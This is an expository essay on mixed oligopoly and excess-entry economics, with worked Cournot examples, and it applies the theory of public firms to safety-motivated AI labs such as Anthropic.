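# Free entry, excess entry and the public firm: from mixed oligopoly to safety-motivated AI labs

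## The public firm, its private rivals and free entry

Economists use models of mixed oligopoly to study what happens when a firm that cares about social welfare enters a market, or changes course in one it already serves. Other firms may stay out, come in, or merely change places with it. An oligopoly is a market with few sellers, each large enough to move the price. It is mixed when at least one seller pursues social welfare and the others pursue profit. Economists call the welfare-minded seller the public firm because the state owns it in the classic models. Typical examples are state-owned banks, broadcasters and power companies that compete with private ones.

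Suppose a government founds a bank that makes a tenth of a country's loans. If the private banks go on lending as before, borrowers get more credit. If a private bank of the same size closes, or never opens, borrowers get the same amount of credit from a different lender. The new bank might also attract private banks, say by showing that people in a neglected region repay their loans. The same possibilities arise when someone founds an AI company for the sake of safety in a field that other companies can also join.

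Poyago-Theotoky (2024), in *Mixed Oligopoly and Public Enterprises*, traces the research to a 1966 article by Merrill and Schneider, who placed the mixed market between state ownership of a whole industry and private ownership under regulation and antitrust law. The case for a public firm is that oligopolists hold back output to keep prices high, and a firm with an aim other than profit might make up part of the shortfall. De Fraja and Delbono (1990), in *Game Theoretic Models of Mixed Oligopoly*, describe public and private firms that compete on an equal basis and use only market instruments, so the public firm cannot license, tax or ban its rivals.

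A mixed oligopoly usually includes a state-owned firm, but it doesn't have to. *A survey of the mixed oligopoly literature* defines the field as the study of markets in which a small number of firms have different objectives, and it also covers markets in which profit-maximizing firms compete with worker-managed firms.

### Competition in quantities

Most of these models use Cournot competition, which the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot described in 1838. All firms sell the same good. Each chooses how much to make, and the price then settles at the level where buyers take the total output. A firm that makes one more unit earns the price of that unit but slightly lowers the price of everything else it sells, so it makes less than it would if its output had no effect on the price. The market is in equilibrium when no firm could earn more by changing its quantity while the others keep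 theirs fixed.

The extra unit also lowers the price that every other seller gets. Polo (2016), in *Entry Games and Free Entry Equilibria*, treats this loss as a negative externality that the firm imposes on its rivals.

Under free entry, any firm may enter the market by paying a fixed entry cost, such as the price of a first plant, that does not depend on how much it later produces. Polo models entry as a two-stage game. A large group of potential entrants first decide whether to pay the entry cost, and those that pay then learn how many have entered and compete. A potential entrant therefore has to work backwards from what one more firm could expect to earn to decide whether to pay. Economists who study how established firms keep rivals out use a different game, in which the established firm acts before the others decide whether to enter.

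Entry stops when every firm in the market covers its entry cost and one more firm would not. The marginal entrant, the firm for which entry is just worthwhile, earns exactly enough to cover its entry cost and makes zero profit. If all firms are alike, this zero-profit condition holds for every one of them. A firm at zero profit still earns an ordinary return on its capital, because economists count that return as a cost.

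The argument here depends heavily on the assumption that firms are alike. Polo defends it for the long run, arguing that patents, private know-how and other barriers to the best technology tend to disappear with time. How well that describes a given industry is an empirical question. The assumption can also be weakened to let some firms have lasting advantages and earn a profit, as long as the marginal entrants are alike.

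### A market for eight firms

In a simple numerical example, the price is 20 minus total output, each firm's production cost is half its output squared, and the entry cost is 6. This is a special case of what Poyago-Theotoky calls the canonical model, which De Fraja and Delbono introduced in 1989. In the general model, the price is *a* − *Q*, where *Q* is total output, and a firm that makes *q* units has a cost of *f* + (*k*/2)*q*². In the example, *a* is 20, *k* is 1 and *f* is 6.

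One unit costs 0.5 to make, two units cost 2 and four units cost 8, so each additional unit costs more than the last. Economists choose such costs because, if every unit cost the same at every firm, a public firm willing to sell at cost could serve all the buyers, leaving no private rivals to study.

Take a market of *n* private firms and no public one. When a firm expands a little, it gains the price on the additional output. It loses *q*, because the price falls on the *q* units it already sells, and it pays a further *q* in production cost. It gains nothing more from expanding once the price equals 2*q*. If all *n* firms make the same quantity, then 20 − *nq* = 2*q*, and so

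*q* = 20 / (*n* + 2).

The firm's revenue is 2*q* times *q*, and its production cost is half of *q*². That leaves 1.5*q*² to set against the entry cost.

| Private firms | Output of each | Total output | Price | Earnings before entry cost | Profit after entry cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 37.50 | 31.50 |
| 4 | 3.33 | 13.33 | 6.67 | 16.67 | 10.67 |
| 7 | 2.22 | 15.56 | 4.44 | 7.41 | 1.41 |
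| 8 | 2.00 | 16.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 0.00 |
| 9 | 1.82 | 16.36 | 3.64 | 4.96 | −1.04 |

With seven firms in the market, an eighth can enter without loss, but if a ninth entered, all nine would lose money. Free entry therefore leads to 8 private firms that make 2 units each, for a total output of 16 and a price of 4. Each firm takes in 8 and spends 2 on production, leaving 6, which equals the entry cost.

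No firm can do better by changing only its own output. If one of the eight made 2.5 units while the others kept to 2, the price would drop to 3.5 and the firm's earnings before the entry cost would fall from 6 to about 5.6. If it made 1.5 units instead, the price would rise to 4.5 and its earnings would also be about 5.6.

The number of private firms is fixed in the short run and set by free entry in the long run. Neither term refers to a specific length of time. Suppose that demand grows, so that the price becomes 22 minus total output. In the short run the same eight firms make 2.2 units each, the price is 4.4, and each firm has a profit of 1.26. Those profits attract a ninth firm. In the long run nine firms make 2 units each, the price is back at 4, and profits are back at zero. Someone who looked only at the short run would conclude that growth in demand had raised the price and profits.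 A change in a public firm's conduct needs to be analyzed in the same two ways, first with the number of rivals fixed and then after rivals have had time to enter or leave.

Economists normally judge these outcomes by welfare, measured as consumer surplus plus the profits of all firms. Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they did pay. In the market of eight firms, the keenest buyer would have paid almost 20 and pays 4, a gain of nearly 16, while the last buyer gains almost nothing. The average gain is 8 per unit, so consumer surplus on the 16 units sold is 128. Profits are zero, so welfare is also 128.

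We can calculate the same figure without the price, because a payment only moves money from buyers to sellers. The 16 units are worth 192 to the people who buy them. Producing them costs 16 and entry costs 48, which leaves 128. This measure counts rivals' profits as much as the public firm's own, so winning a customer from a rival is no gain in itself. Each firm that enters also costs 6, however much it adds to output.

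A private firm producing 2 units could make a little more at a cost of about 2 a unit, and a buyer would pay nearly 4 a unit for it. The firm doesn't, because the extra output would lower the price of its other sales. A firm that cares about welfare seems to have a reason to keep producing until price equals the cost of one more unit (marginal cost pricing), though whether that is its best rule depends on what its rivals do. Eight firms satisfy the zero-profit condition, but that doesn't make eight the best number. Free entry can bring in more firms than welfare would justify, which economists call excess entry.

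### Why compare an AI lab with a public firm?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models close to the most capable in existence. A few of them are safety-motivated labs, whose stated purpose includes reducing the dangers of advanced AI as well as making a profit. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes itself in *Making AI systems you can rely on* as "an AI safety and research company". It is a Delaware public benefit corporation. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), this form lets a board pursue stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit together. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation defines that benefit as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity in the long term. The company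 explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its board may therefore weigh effects on outsiders alongside returns to stockholders, for instance when deciding whether to deploy a system.

On paper, this puts the lab somewhere between a public firm and a private one. Economists model a partly public firm as maximizing a weighted average of welfare and its own profit. The weight on profit, from 0 to 1, is the degree of privatization.

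The theory can also account for the dangers of AI. For polluting industries, Poyago-Theotoky adds consumer surplus, profits and tax receipts and subtracts the damage from total emissions. A safety-motivated lab could likewise subtract the expected harm from all AI systems, including its rivals'. How other developers respond then matters a great deal to the lab. Harm may fall if the lab replaces a less careful developer, even though total output stays the same, but it may rise if the lab draws such a developer into the market.

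One limit to the likeness is funding. A state can cover its firm's losses out of taxes, whereas Anthropic depends on private finance. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's stock-market filing, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the total Anthropic has raised at $141 billion. The filing, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is dated 26 October 2026 and prepares a sale of shares to the public, which would not in itself make Anthropic a public firm in the economists' sense. A privately financed lab can run at a loss only for as long as its investors will tolerate it. The closest match in the theory is a public firm that must cover its costs, a constraint that some economists impose and many leave out.

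Anthropic's aim is also self-declared, whereas in a model the economist writes down the welfare measure and assumes that the public firm maximizes it. Much depends on how Anthropic's leaders interpret that aim. ABC News, in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), reported that the share filing leaves the company "wiggle room" and that pressure for profit after the listing will test the commitment. Mowshowitz reads the filing as leaving the founders largely in charge. On his reading, they and the employees can together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which shares with stockholders the power to elect the board. None of this makes the stated purpose false, but the weight the lab puts on welfare has to be inferred from its conduct.

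The standard welfare measure leaves out part of that purpose. Anthropic says it wants to start a "race to the top" in which developers compete to build the safest systems. According to the Harvard Law School Forum, its founders also believe the company can lead on safety only if it leads in technology and sales too. So the lab hopes to change how its rivals behave, while a firm in Cournot's market can affect its rivals only through the price.

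Finally, the lab's product is partly research. Anthropic sells access to Claude and regularly publishes what it learns. In the market of eight firms, additional output from one seller can only lower the others' earnings. A published finding may raise them, because rivals and potential entrants can use it for free. Poyago-Theotoky discusses this public-good character of knowledge and notes that the term "public firm", read broadly, includes university laboratories and scientific non-profits. A safety-motivated lab may therefore discourage entry by taking customers and encourage it by sharing knowledge, but the market of eight firms includes only the first effect.

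## Why free entry can bring too many firms: results from 1976 to 1987

Economists long presumed that easier entry makes a market serve the public better, because new firms add to output and push the price down. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, observed that many economists still held this view, even though several papers from the previous ten years had contradicted it.

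Spence in 1976, and Dixit and Stiglitz in 1977, showed that too few firms may enter when each sells its own variety of a good. A few years later, Perry and others found a tendency towards too many firms when all sell the same good. *A Welfare Analysis of Barriers to Entry* (von Weizsäcker, 1980) challenged the common belief that governments should encourage entry wherever economies of scale or product differentiation hinder it. Von Weizsäcker modelled economies of scale and, separately, goodwill, a variant of product differentiation. In both models he found plausible conditions under which more protection for established firms would raise welfare. He concluded that economists should study each industry more closely before calling for more entry.

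Mankiw and Whinston then explained why the results differed by looking at what happens to the sales of the firms already in the market.

### What the eighth firm adds

Suppose only seven firms have entered the numerical market described earlier, one fewer than free entry brings. Each makes 2.22 units and a profit of 1.41. An eighth firm then enters and makes 2 units. The other seven respond to the lower price by cutting their output to 2 units each, a total cut of 1.56 units. Market output therefore rises by only 0.44 units. The entrant's other 1.56 units are business stealing, which means sales taken from existing firms.

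The eighth firm makes zero profit, so it neither gains nor loses by entering. Its seven rivals together lose 9.85, while buyers gain 7.01 because the price falls from 4.44 to 4. Society is therefore 2.84 worse off, but the eighth firm had no reason to take that loss into account.

Most of the rivals' loss is a transfer to their customers on the units they still sell. The damage comes from the units they no longer make. Each of those was worth more than 4 to a buyer and cost little more than 2 to produce, and the rivals earned the difference. The eighth firm replaces those units, but it must first spend 6 on entry.

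The same calculation for other numbers of firms gives the following totals.

| Firms | Price | Consumer surplus | Total profits | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.67 | 88.9 | 42.7 | 131.6 |
| 5 | 5.71 | 102.0 | 31.2 | 133.3 |
| 6 | 5.00 | 112.5 | 20.3 | 132.8 |
| 7 | 4.44 | 121.0 | 9.9 | 130.8 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 128.0 | 0.0 | 128.0 |
| 9 | 3.64 | 133.9 | −9.4 | 124.5 |

Welfare is highest with five firms, but free entry brings in eight. Welfare is then about 4 percent lower than it would be with five.

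Buyers gain from every entrant, including the sixth, seventh and eighth, so entry is excessive here only because welfare also counts firms' profits.

### The proof

Mankiw and Whinston assume that firms are identical and play the two-stage entry game that Polo later used, with an entry cost of *K*. They don't specify the form of competition. They assume that as the number of firms rises, total output rises towards a finite limit and output per firm falls. They also assume that the price is never below marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, and that a firm's marginal cost doesn't fall as it produces more.

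They compare free entry with the choice of a planner who can set the number of firms but can't tell them how much to produce. Economists call this a second-best problem. They argue that the limit on the planner is realistic because oligopolists don't break the law when they independently refrain from undercutting each other.

Let *n* be the number of firms, *q* the output of each, *P* the price, *c* the production cost of one firm and *c*′ its marginal cost. Each firm's profit is

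π = *Pq* − *c* − *K*.

Welfare *W* is the value of total output to buyers, minus production costs and entry costs. If *n* rises slightly, total output changes by *q*, which the entrant makes, plus *n*(d*q*/d*n*), which is negative because the others cut back. Buyers value each additional unit at *P*. The change in welfare is therefore

d*W*/d*n* = *P*[*q* + *n*(d*q*/d*n*)] − *c* − *nc*′(d*q*/d*n*) − *K*,

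and collecting terms gives

d*W*/d*n* = π + *n*(*P* − *c*′)(d*q*/d*n*).

The entrant considers only its own profit, π. The remaining term is the change in the other firms' output multiplied by society's net gain on each unit, which is price minus marginal cost. This term is negative whenever price exceeds marginal cost and the other firms produce less after entry.

At the number of firms that maximizes welfare, d*W*/d*n* is zero, so π must be positive and another firm can still make money by entering. Profit per firm falls as more firms enter, and entry continues until π reaches zero. By then there are more firms than the number that maximizes welfare.

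With eight firms in the numerical market, π is 0, the price exceeds marginal cost by 2, and each firm's output falls by 0.2 per entrant, so the formula gives 8 × 2 × (−0.2) = −3.2. This is the slope at eight firms, whereas the loss of 2.84 calculated above is for the whole step from seven firms to eight.

The bias disappears if established firms don't cut their output when a new firm enters. It also disappears if firms are price-takers, meaning they act as if their own output didn't affect the price. Price-takers produce until marginal cost equals price, so the last units they stop making when a firm enters were worth only what they cost to make.

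Suzumura and Kiyono (1987), in *Entry Barriers and Economic Welfare*, studied a market close to Cournot's. They compared free entry with the best outcome under a government that can set the number of firms and make them price at marginal cost, and under one that can set only the number. Free entry brings too many firms by either standard. In the numerical market, the more powerful government would have five firms make 3.33 units each, for a welfare of 136.7. Each firm would lose 0.44, so the government would have to subsidize them. Limiting the number to five without controlling output raises welfare from 128 under free entry to 133.3, about 61% of the possible gain.

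### Licence fees and conditions on entry

Mankiw and Whinston point out that a tax on entry, such as a licence fee, could correct the excess. In the numerical market, any fee between about 3.4 and 6.2 would leave exactly five firms. The fee itself only moves money from firms to the state, but buyers would bear its cost, since the price would rise from 4 to 5.71. Mankiw and Whinston add that abolishing an existing restriction on entry might do harm.

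Kim (2001) objects in *Excess Entry, Entry Regulation, and Entrant's Incentive* that a simple limit on the number of firms does not account for how entrants would respond. A firm that needs permission to enter will offer to produce more than it otherwise would, as long as entry is still profitable. Kim would therefore admit any firm that commits to producing enough to make its entry worthwhile for society.

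This helps only slightly in the numerical market. A sixth firm making its usual 2.5 units lowers welfare by 0.5. If the regulator made it produce about 3.1 units, the best possible requirement, its entry would still lower welfare by 0.3. Each extra unit costs a firm more to produce than the last, so concentrating output in one entrant is expensive. Kim's proposal works better where a large entrant can produce as cheaply as several small ones.

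### How large is the excess?

Mankiw and Whinston analyze a market with linear demand and a constant cost per unit. If the best number of firms is three, seven enter; if it is five, thirteen enter; and if it is eight, twenty-six enter. With *n* as the number of firms, (*n* + 1)² equals the ratio of market size to entry cost under free entry, while (*n* + 1)³ equals the same ratio at the best number. The gap between the two numbers of firms therefore widens as the market grows or entry gets cheaper.

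The welfare loss also shrinks, from 7.8 percent of the surplus the market could yield if entry cost nothing when the best number of firms is three, to 3.8 percent when it is eight. Mankiw and Whinston prove that the loss goes to zero as the entry cost does, provided that competition among many firms brings the price down to marginal cost. If entry cost 0.06 instead of 6 in the numerical example, free entry would bring 98 firms where 58 would be best, but welfare would be only half a percent below its maximum. Polo infers that policies that enlarge markets, such as free trade, can reduce the distortion without limiting entry.

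A low entry cost does not bring the same benefit in a cartel. Suppose that firms always hold total output at the monopoly level, however many of them there are. Each new firm then adds an entry cost but no output, so one firm would be best. Firms nevertheless keep entering until their total entry costs equal the entire monopoly profit. When the entry cost is tiny, this wastes half of the market's potential surplus.

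### When the number of firms must be whole

The proof above allows a fractional number of firms. Mankiw and Whinston show that when the number must be whole, free entry can also bring too few firms, but at most one too few.

Suppose welfare is highest with five firms, so the fifth firm raises it. The units the fifth firm adds are worth at most the price buyers paid when there were four firms. The other four also cut their output when it enters, and they were selling that output at or above its cost. The fifth firm's contribution to welfare therefore can't exceed the profit each of the four was making before it entered. If that contribution is positive, all four were covering their costs, so free entry brings at least four firms.

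If the firms in the numerical example are price-takers, free entry brings in one firm too few. Four firms would each make a profit of 2. A fifth would raise welfare from 136 to 136.7, but each of the five would then lose 0.44, so the fifth firm stays out.

When the best number of firms is very small, having one too few can cause a large loss. If the entry cost were 80, a lone firm in the numerical market would earn only 66.7 before paying it, so nobody would enter. Yet buyers and the firm together would gain 88.9, more than the entry cost, because a monopolist can't capture everything its product is worth to its customers. Mankiw and Whinston give another case, in which a lone firm charges the monopoly price but two firms would compete the price down to cost. The second firm stays out because it could never recover even a small entry cost, and the loss approaches a quarter of the potential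 surplus. Simulations by Perry, which they cite, suggest that the restriction to whole numbers of firms matters only when free entry would bring one or two.

### Variety

When each firm sells its own version of a product, an entrant may offer some buyers a version they prefer. Those buyers pay less for it than it is worth to them, so the entrant doesn't collect the whole benefit. This gives firms too little reason to enter, which is the opposite of the effect of business stealing.

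Mankiw and Whinston follow Spence in writing the buyers' total benefit as *G*[*f*(*q*₁) + … + *f*(*qₙ*)]. The function *f* rises more and more slowly with quantity, so buyers would rather have a little of several versions than a lot of one. The change in welfare then has an additional term:

d*W*/d*n* = π + *n*(*P* − *c*′)(d*q*/d*n*) + *G*′[*f*(*q*) − *qf*′(*q*)].

Here *G*′*f*(*q*) is what the new version is worth to buyers, and *G*′*f*′(*q*)*q* is what they pay for it.

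Spence assumed that *f* is a power of *q* with an exponent below 1, and that firms take *G*′ as given when they choose their output. The variety term then always outweighs business stealing, and too few firms enter. Koenker and Perry kept Spence's *f* in 1981 but let firms anticipate how rivals would react, and found cases in which too many enter. Mankiw and Whinston give a different *f* for which entry is excessive even when firms behave as Spence assumed. Whether entry is excessive thus depends on details of taste and conduct, and there is no general theoretical answer.

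We can adapt the numerical market to show this. The price of each firm's product is 20, minus the firm's own output, minus *s* times the combined output of its rivals. The products are identical when *s* is 1 and hardly compete when *s* is near 0. Production costs are unchanged, but entry now costs 37.5.

| *s* | Firms under free entry | Welfare under free entry | Best number | Welfare at best number |
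|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50.0 | 1 | 51.4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 75.0 | 3 | 75.0 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 275.0 | 13 | 278.9 |

Free entry brings too many firms when the products are identical, too few when they are very different, and the right number in between. But with the entry cost back at 6, too many firms enter in all three cases, so variety doesn't guarantee a change from too many firms to too few.

Finding out which effect is stronger in a real industry requires measuring both. Berry and Waldfogel (1999) made one of the first attempts in *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting*. They used advertising prices, numbers of stations and listening figures from 135 US metropolitan markets to estimate how listening and revenue change with the number of stations. If a new station mostly takes its listeners from existing stations, its revenue is greater than the value it adds.

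They also need the stations' costs, which they infer by assuming free entry. If a city has twenty stations, the twentieth presumably covers its costs and a twenty-first would not. Similarly, someone who observed eight firms in the numerical market and could work out their earnings would conclude that the cost of entry is between 4.96 and 6. The inference fails if a shortage of frequencies, or anything else besides a lack of profit, keeps the next station off the air.

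The variety term is hard to measure for radio. Listeners pay nothing, so a station's revenue reflects the value of its audience to advertisers, not the benefit to listeners, such as a jazz fan who gains a jazz station. An estimate based on revenue alone would leave out that benefit and overstate the case against entry.

### Later extensions and exceptions

Firms often invest in cutting their production costs after they enter and before they compete on output. Okuno-Fujiwara and Suzumura, in *Symmetric Cournot Oligopoly and Economic Welfare*, add this step to the model and find that free entry still brings too many firms.

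*Free entry versus socially optimal entry* (Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras, 2014) relaxes the condition on costs. It proves that business stealing leads to excess entry in Cournot markets even if production gets somewhat cheaper with scale, though in one of its examples free entry brings the same number of firms as a planner would choose. It also proves that too few firms enter when an entrant leads its rivals to produce more. An AI lab that published research its rivals could use to expand might be such an entrant.

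With network effects, the theorem can fail even when established firms do cut their output. A good has network effects if its value to each buyer rises with the number of people who use it or a compatible good. Gama and Samano (2021) find in *Free and second‐best entry in oligopolies with network effects* that free entry may bring too many or too few firms into such a market when their products are fully compatible.

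Hattori and Yoshikawa study firms whose products' appeal depends on a shared resource, such as hotels on the same beach. Entry may be excessive or insufficient, depending on how much business an entrant takes from other firms and how it affects the resource. But if firms commit in advance, too many enter and the resource declines, even when entry costs nothing.

In the numerical market, keeping firms out raises welfare but lowers output, from 16 units with eight firms to 14.3 with five. Output need not fall if firms differ in their costs and each knows only its own. Bisceglia, Padilla and colleagues (2024) show in *On excessive entry in Bayes‐Cournot oligopoly* that in a Cournot market of this kind, a moderate entry cost raises expected output as well as welfare, and that buyers might gain too.

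## How free entry reversed the advice to the public firm, 1989 to 2007

In 1989 economists found that a firm trying to maximize welfare can do more harm than good by producing until the price equals its marginal cost, because private rivals respond by producing less. Their models held the number of rivals fixed. In 2005 economists found that the firm should follow this rule if private firms can enter and leave the market.

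### A public firm with six fixed rivals

Suppose a public firm operates in the numerical market beside six private firms, and no firm can enter or leave. The public firm has the same costs as its rivals, so its marginal cost equals its output, *q*₀. Under marginal cost pricing, it expands until the price equals *q*₀. A private firm that makes *q* units still stops expanding when the price equals 2*q*. The public firm therefore makes twice as much as each rival, and total output is 8*q*. Solving 20 − 8*q* = 2*q* gives *q* = 2.

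The public firm makes 4 units, its rivals make 2 each, and the price is 4. The rivals break even. The public firm takes in 16 and spends 8 on production and 6 on entry, which leaves a profit of 2. Adding the consumer surplus of 128 gives total welfare of 130.

Suppose the public firm cuts its output from 4 units to 3.9. Buyers valued the lost output at about 4 per unit, which is also about what it cost to make, so society loses almost nothing. But the price rises slightly, and the six rivals together make 0.075 units more. Those units are also worth about 4 each to buyers but cost only about 2 each to make, so welfare rises by about 0.14. Further cuts raise welfare until the public firm makes 2.7 units, where welfare peaks at 131.0. Cuts beyond that point lower welfare, because the gap between what the lost units are worth to buyers and what they cost to make has grown too large for the rivals'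 extra output to offset.

*An Analysis of Entry-then-Privatization Model* (Lee, Matsumura and Sato, 2017) proves the first step of this argument for general demand and cost functions. If the number of firms is fixed and the public firm starts out maximizing only welfare, giving it a little concern for profit always raises welfare.

The public firm can't reach the better outcome just by announcing that it will make 2.7 units. If its rivals believed it, they would make 2.16 units each and the price would be 4.32. Because that price is well above the public firm's marginal cost of 2.7, a firm that maximizes welfare would want to produce more. The rivals can foresee this and hold back from the start. To reach the better outcome, the public firm must either choose its output first and stick to it, or pursue an objective other than welfare.

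De Fraja and Delbono (1989), in *Alternative Strategies of a Public Enterprise in Oligopoly*, compared four regimes for a market with a fixed number of firms. These are the results for the numerical example with one public firm and six private firms.

| Regime | Public firm's output | Output of each other firm | Price | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public firm maximizes welfare; all firms choose together | 4.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 130.0 |
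| Public firm maximizes profit; all firms choose together | 2.22 | 2.22 | 4.44 | 130.8 |
| Public firm maximizes welfare and chooses first | 2.70 | 2.16 | 4.32 | 131.0 |
| Government runs all seven firms | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 133.0 |

When all firms choose at the same time and the public firm has three or more private rivals, welfare is higher if the public firm maximizes profit, as its rivals do, than if it maximizes welfare. With one rival, welfare is 116 if the public firm maximizes welfare and 113 if it maximizes profit. With two rivals, the figures are 126.4 and 126.0.

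De Fraja and Delbono concluded that when there are enough firms, the best strategy for a welfare maximizer is "to act as if it wanted to maximize its profit". They had called this result "rather paradoxical" in their 1986 working paper, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Welfare Maximizing Oligopolist*. Poyago-Theotoky explained that marginal cost pricing brings total output closer to what buyers would want but divides production inefficiently, since the public firm spends 4 on its last unit while a private firm could make another for about 2. When there are many rivals, total output is high anyway, so the inefficient division matters more. She added that a public firm that can choose first should stay public, however many rivals it has.

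De Fraja and Delbono compared only a public firm that maximizes welfare with one that maximizes profit. In *Partial privatization in mixed duopoly*, Matsumura (1998) allowed the government to sell some of the firm's shares, so that the firm gives weight to both aims. He found that with one private rival, neither full nationalization nor full privatization is best.

In the numerical market, a public firm that puts a weight α on its own profit expands until the price equals (1 + α)*q*₀. To make it choose 2.7 units at a price of 4.32, α must be 0.6. With *n* private rivals the best weight is *n*/(*n* + 4), which is 0.2 for one rival, 0.6 for six and close to 1 for very many. Even with a fixed number of rivals, acting like an ordinary profit maximizer (α = 1) only approximates the best rule, though the approximation is better when there are more rivals.

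### Privatization when products vary

Anderson, de Palma and Thisse (1997), in *Privatization and efficiency in a differentiated industry*, asked what happens if rivals can also enter or leave. In their model, each firm sells its own version of a product and sets its price. Buyers like variety and spend a fixed total across all versions. Every firm has the same cost per unit and the same fixed cost.

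With a fixed number of firms, privatizing the public firm never raises welfare in this model. De Fraja and Delbono's result differs because they assume Cournot competition, where rivals respond to the public firm's expansion by cutting output that they could produce at lower cost. Here firms compete in prices, and rivals cut their prices when the public firm does. Privatization removes this pressure, so all prices rise.

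The higher prices then attract new firms. *Privatization and entries of foreign enterprises in a differentiated industry* (Matsumura, Matsushima and Ishibashi, 2007) sets out the same model and shows that entry returns the private firms' price to exactly its level before privatization. Buyers lose the public firm's low price but gain more versions to choose from, and the two effects on them cancel out. Private firms make zero profit before and after, so the only remaining effect on welfare is that the public firm's profit or loss disappears.

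For example, suppose buyers spend 100 in total, each unit costs 1 to make and each firm has a fixed cost of 10. Suppose also that the parameter for how easily buyers switch between versions, which runs from 0 to 1, is 0.5. If all firms are private, free entry brings in 5.5 firms (the model allows fractions), each charging 2.22. If one firm is public and sets its price to maximize welfare, it charges 1.29 and takes almost a third of all spending. The private firms still charge 2.22, but only 3.8 of them enter. The public firm loses 3.0. Privatizing it would raise welfare by the same amount, although buyers would be no better off.

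When the firms' products are closer substitutes, the public firm may make a profit, and privatizing it then lowers welfare. In the 1995 version of their paper, Anderson, de Palma and Thisse concluded that governments shouldn't privatize profitable firms, and observed that they often do. Matsumura and colleagues show that the long-run gain from privatization equals the public firm's loss even if the firm is less efficient than its rivals, so a government can still decide by the firm's profit or loss, without separately estimating its inefficiency.

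### Why marginal cost pricing is right under free entry

Matsumura and Kanda (2005), in *Mixed Oligopoly at Free Entry Markets*, studied a market with one public firm and domestic private firms that enter until their profit is zero. They found that the public firm should always purely maximize welfare, which here means pricing at marginal cost, and that a market with a public firm is better than a purely private one if and only if the public firm doesn't lose money.

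In the numerical market, a private firm still stops expanding when the price equals 2*q*, and under free entry it must also break even. These two conditions again give an output of 2 and a price of 4, and neither depends on the public firm's output. If the public firm produces more, the price falls below 4 until enough private firms leave to bring it back, and if the public firm produces less, private firms enter. This holds as long as at least one private firm remains. Lee and colleagues derive the same result for general demand and cost functions, and later research extended it into a broader neutrality result.

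Buyers therefore always get 16 units at a price of 4, which gives them a surplus of 128. Private profits are zero. Welfare is

*W* = 128 + (4*q*₀ − ½*q*₀² − 6).

The expression in brackets is the public firm's profit at a price of 4. It is highest when the firm's marginal cost, *q*₀, equals 4.

| Public firm's output | Private firms | Public firm's profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 0 | 128 |
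| 4 | 6 | 2 | 130 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 128 |
| 8 | 4 | −6 | 122 |

When the public firm raises its output from 2 units to 4, one private firm drops out. That firm spent 2 on production and 6 on entry to make its 2 units. The public firm makes the same 2 units for an additional 6, so society saves 2. If the public firm then goes from 4 units to 6, it displaces another private firm that cost society 8, but it spends an additional 10, so society loses 2. A private firm's average cost, including entry, is 4 a unit, and the public firm should make every unit it can make for less.

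The earlier advice fails under free entry because replacing the public firm's output costs more. When the public firm cuts back in a market with six fixed rivals, firms that have already paid their entry costs replace part of its output for about 2 a unit. Under free entry, new firms replace all of it, and each must first pay the entry cost. Replacing a unit then costs 4, so the public firm gains nothing by giving up units it could make for less.

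Suppose a government follows the fixed-rivals model and has its firm put a weight of 0.6 on profit. With six private firms in the market, the new rule raises welfare from 130 to 131 and gives each private firm a profit of 1.01. Once entry has brought the price back to 4, the public firm produces only 2.5 units, its profit is 0.9 and welfare is 128.9, lower than the 130 before the change.

That last figure assumes 6.75 private firms. If only whole firms can enter, a seventh would lose 0.29 by entering, so it would stay out and the government would keep its gain. The government would not keep its gain in a slightly larger market, where the price is 20.5 minus total output. Under marginal cost pricing, six private firms again enter, and welfare is 138.7. Switching to a weight of 0.6 at first raises welfare to 139.7, but a seventh firm can then enter without loss, and its entry lowers welfare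 to 137.0.

Matsumura and Kanda's second result also follows from the formula. Welfare is 128 without a public firm, so adding one changes welfare by that firm's profit. A public firm with the same costs as its rivals can't lower welfare, because it could break even by copying a private firm, and marginal cost pricing earns it at least as much. A public firm with higher costs can lower welfare. If entry cost it 9 instead of 6, it would lose 1 even at its best output, and welfare would be 127. No other pricing rule would help, because any other output would lose more at a price of 4.

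If the public firm already exists, the test should count the 6 it spent on entry only if the state could get that money back by closing the firm. If the plant has no other use, closing the firm recovers none of the 6, and the firm may be worth keeping even at a modest loss.

These results require rising marginal costs. Lee and colleagues point out that with constant marginal costs, public and private firms coexist under free entry only if the public firm's unit cost happens to equal the free-entry price. Otherwise, either the public firm or its rivals produce nothing.

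Poyago-Theotoky reports that if the entrants are foreign, the public firm should give some weight to profit, because a government that disregards foreign profits would otherwise have the firm produce too much.

### Should a public firm behave like a profit maximizer?

Under free entry, the public firm adds to welfare only through its own profit, but following the advice to behave like a profit maximizer doesn't always earn it the most. In the numerical market, an ordinary profit maximizer makes 2 units, earns nothing and leaves welfare at 128, while a firm that prices at marginal cost makes 4 units, earns 2 and raises welfare to 130.

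The advice to maximize profit is right if the firm takes the price as given. At a price of 4, such a firm chooses *q*₀ to maximize 4*q*₀ − ½*q*₀², which gives 4 units, the same output a welfare maximizer chooses. Under free entry, the advice is wrong if it means withholding output to keep the price up, as an oligopolist does, because new firms replace the missing output and the price doesn't stay up.

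De Fraja and Delbono meant the second kind of profit maximizer, a public firm that behaves exactly like its private rivals, and they recommended it for markets with many firms. Their conclusion is correct if the number of rivals is fixed, as they assumed. Later summaries often leave out this condition and shorten the conclusion to "a public firm facing many private competitors should maximize profit", which is bad advice for any market that new firms can join.

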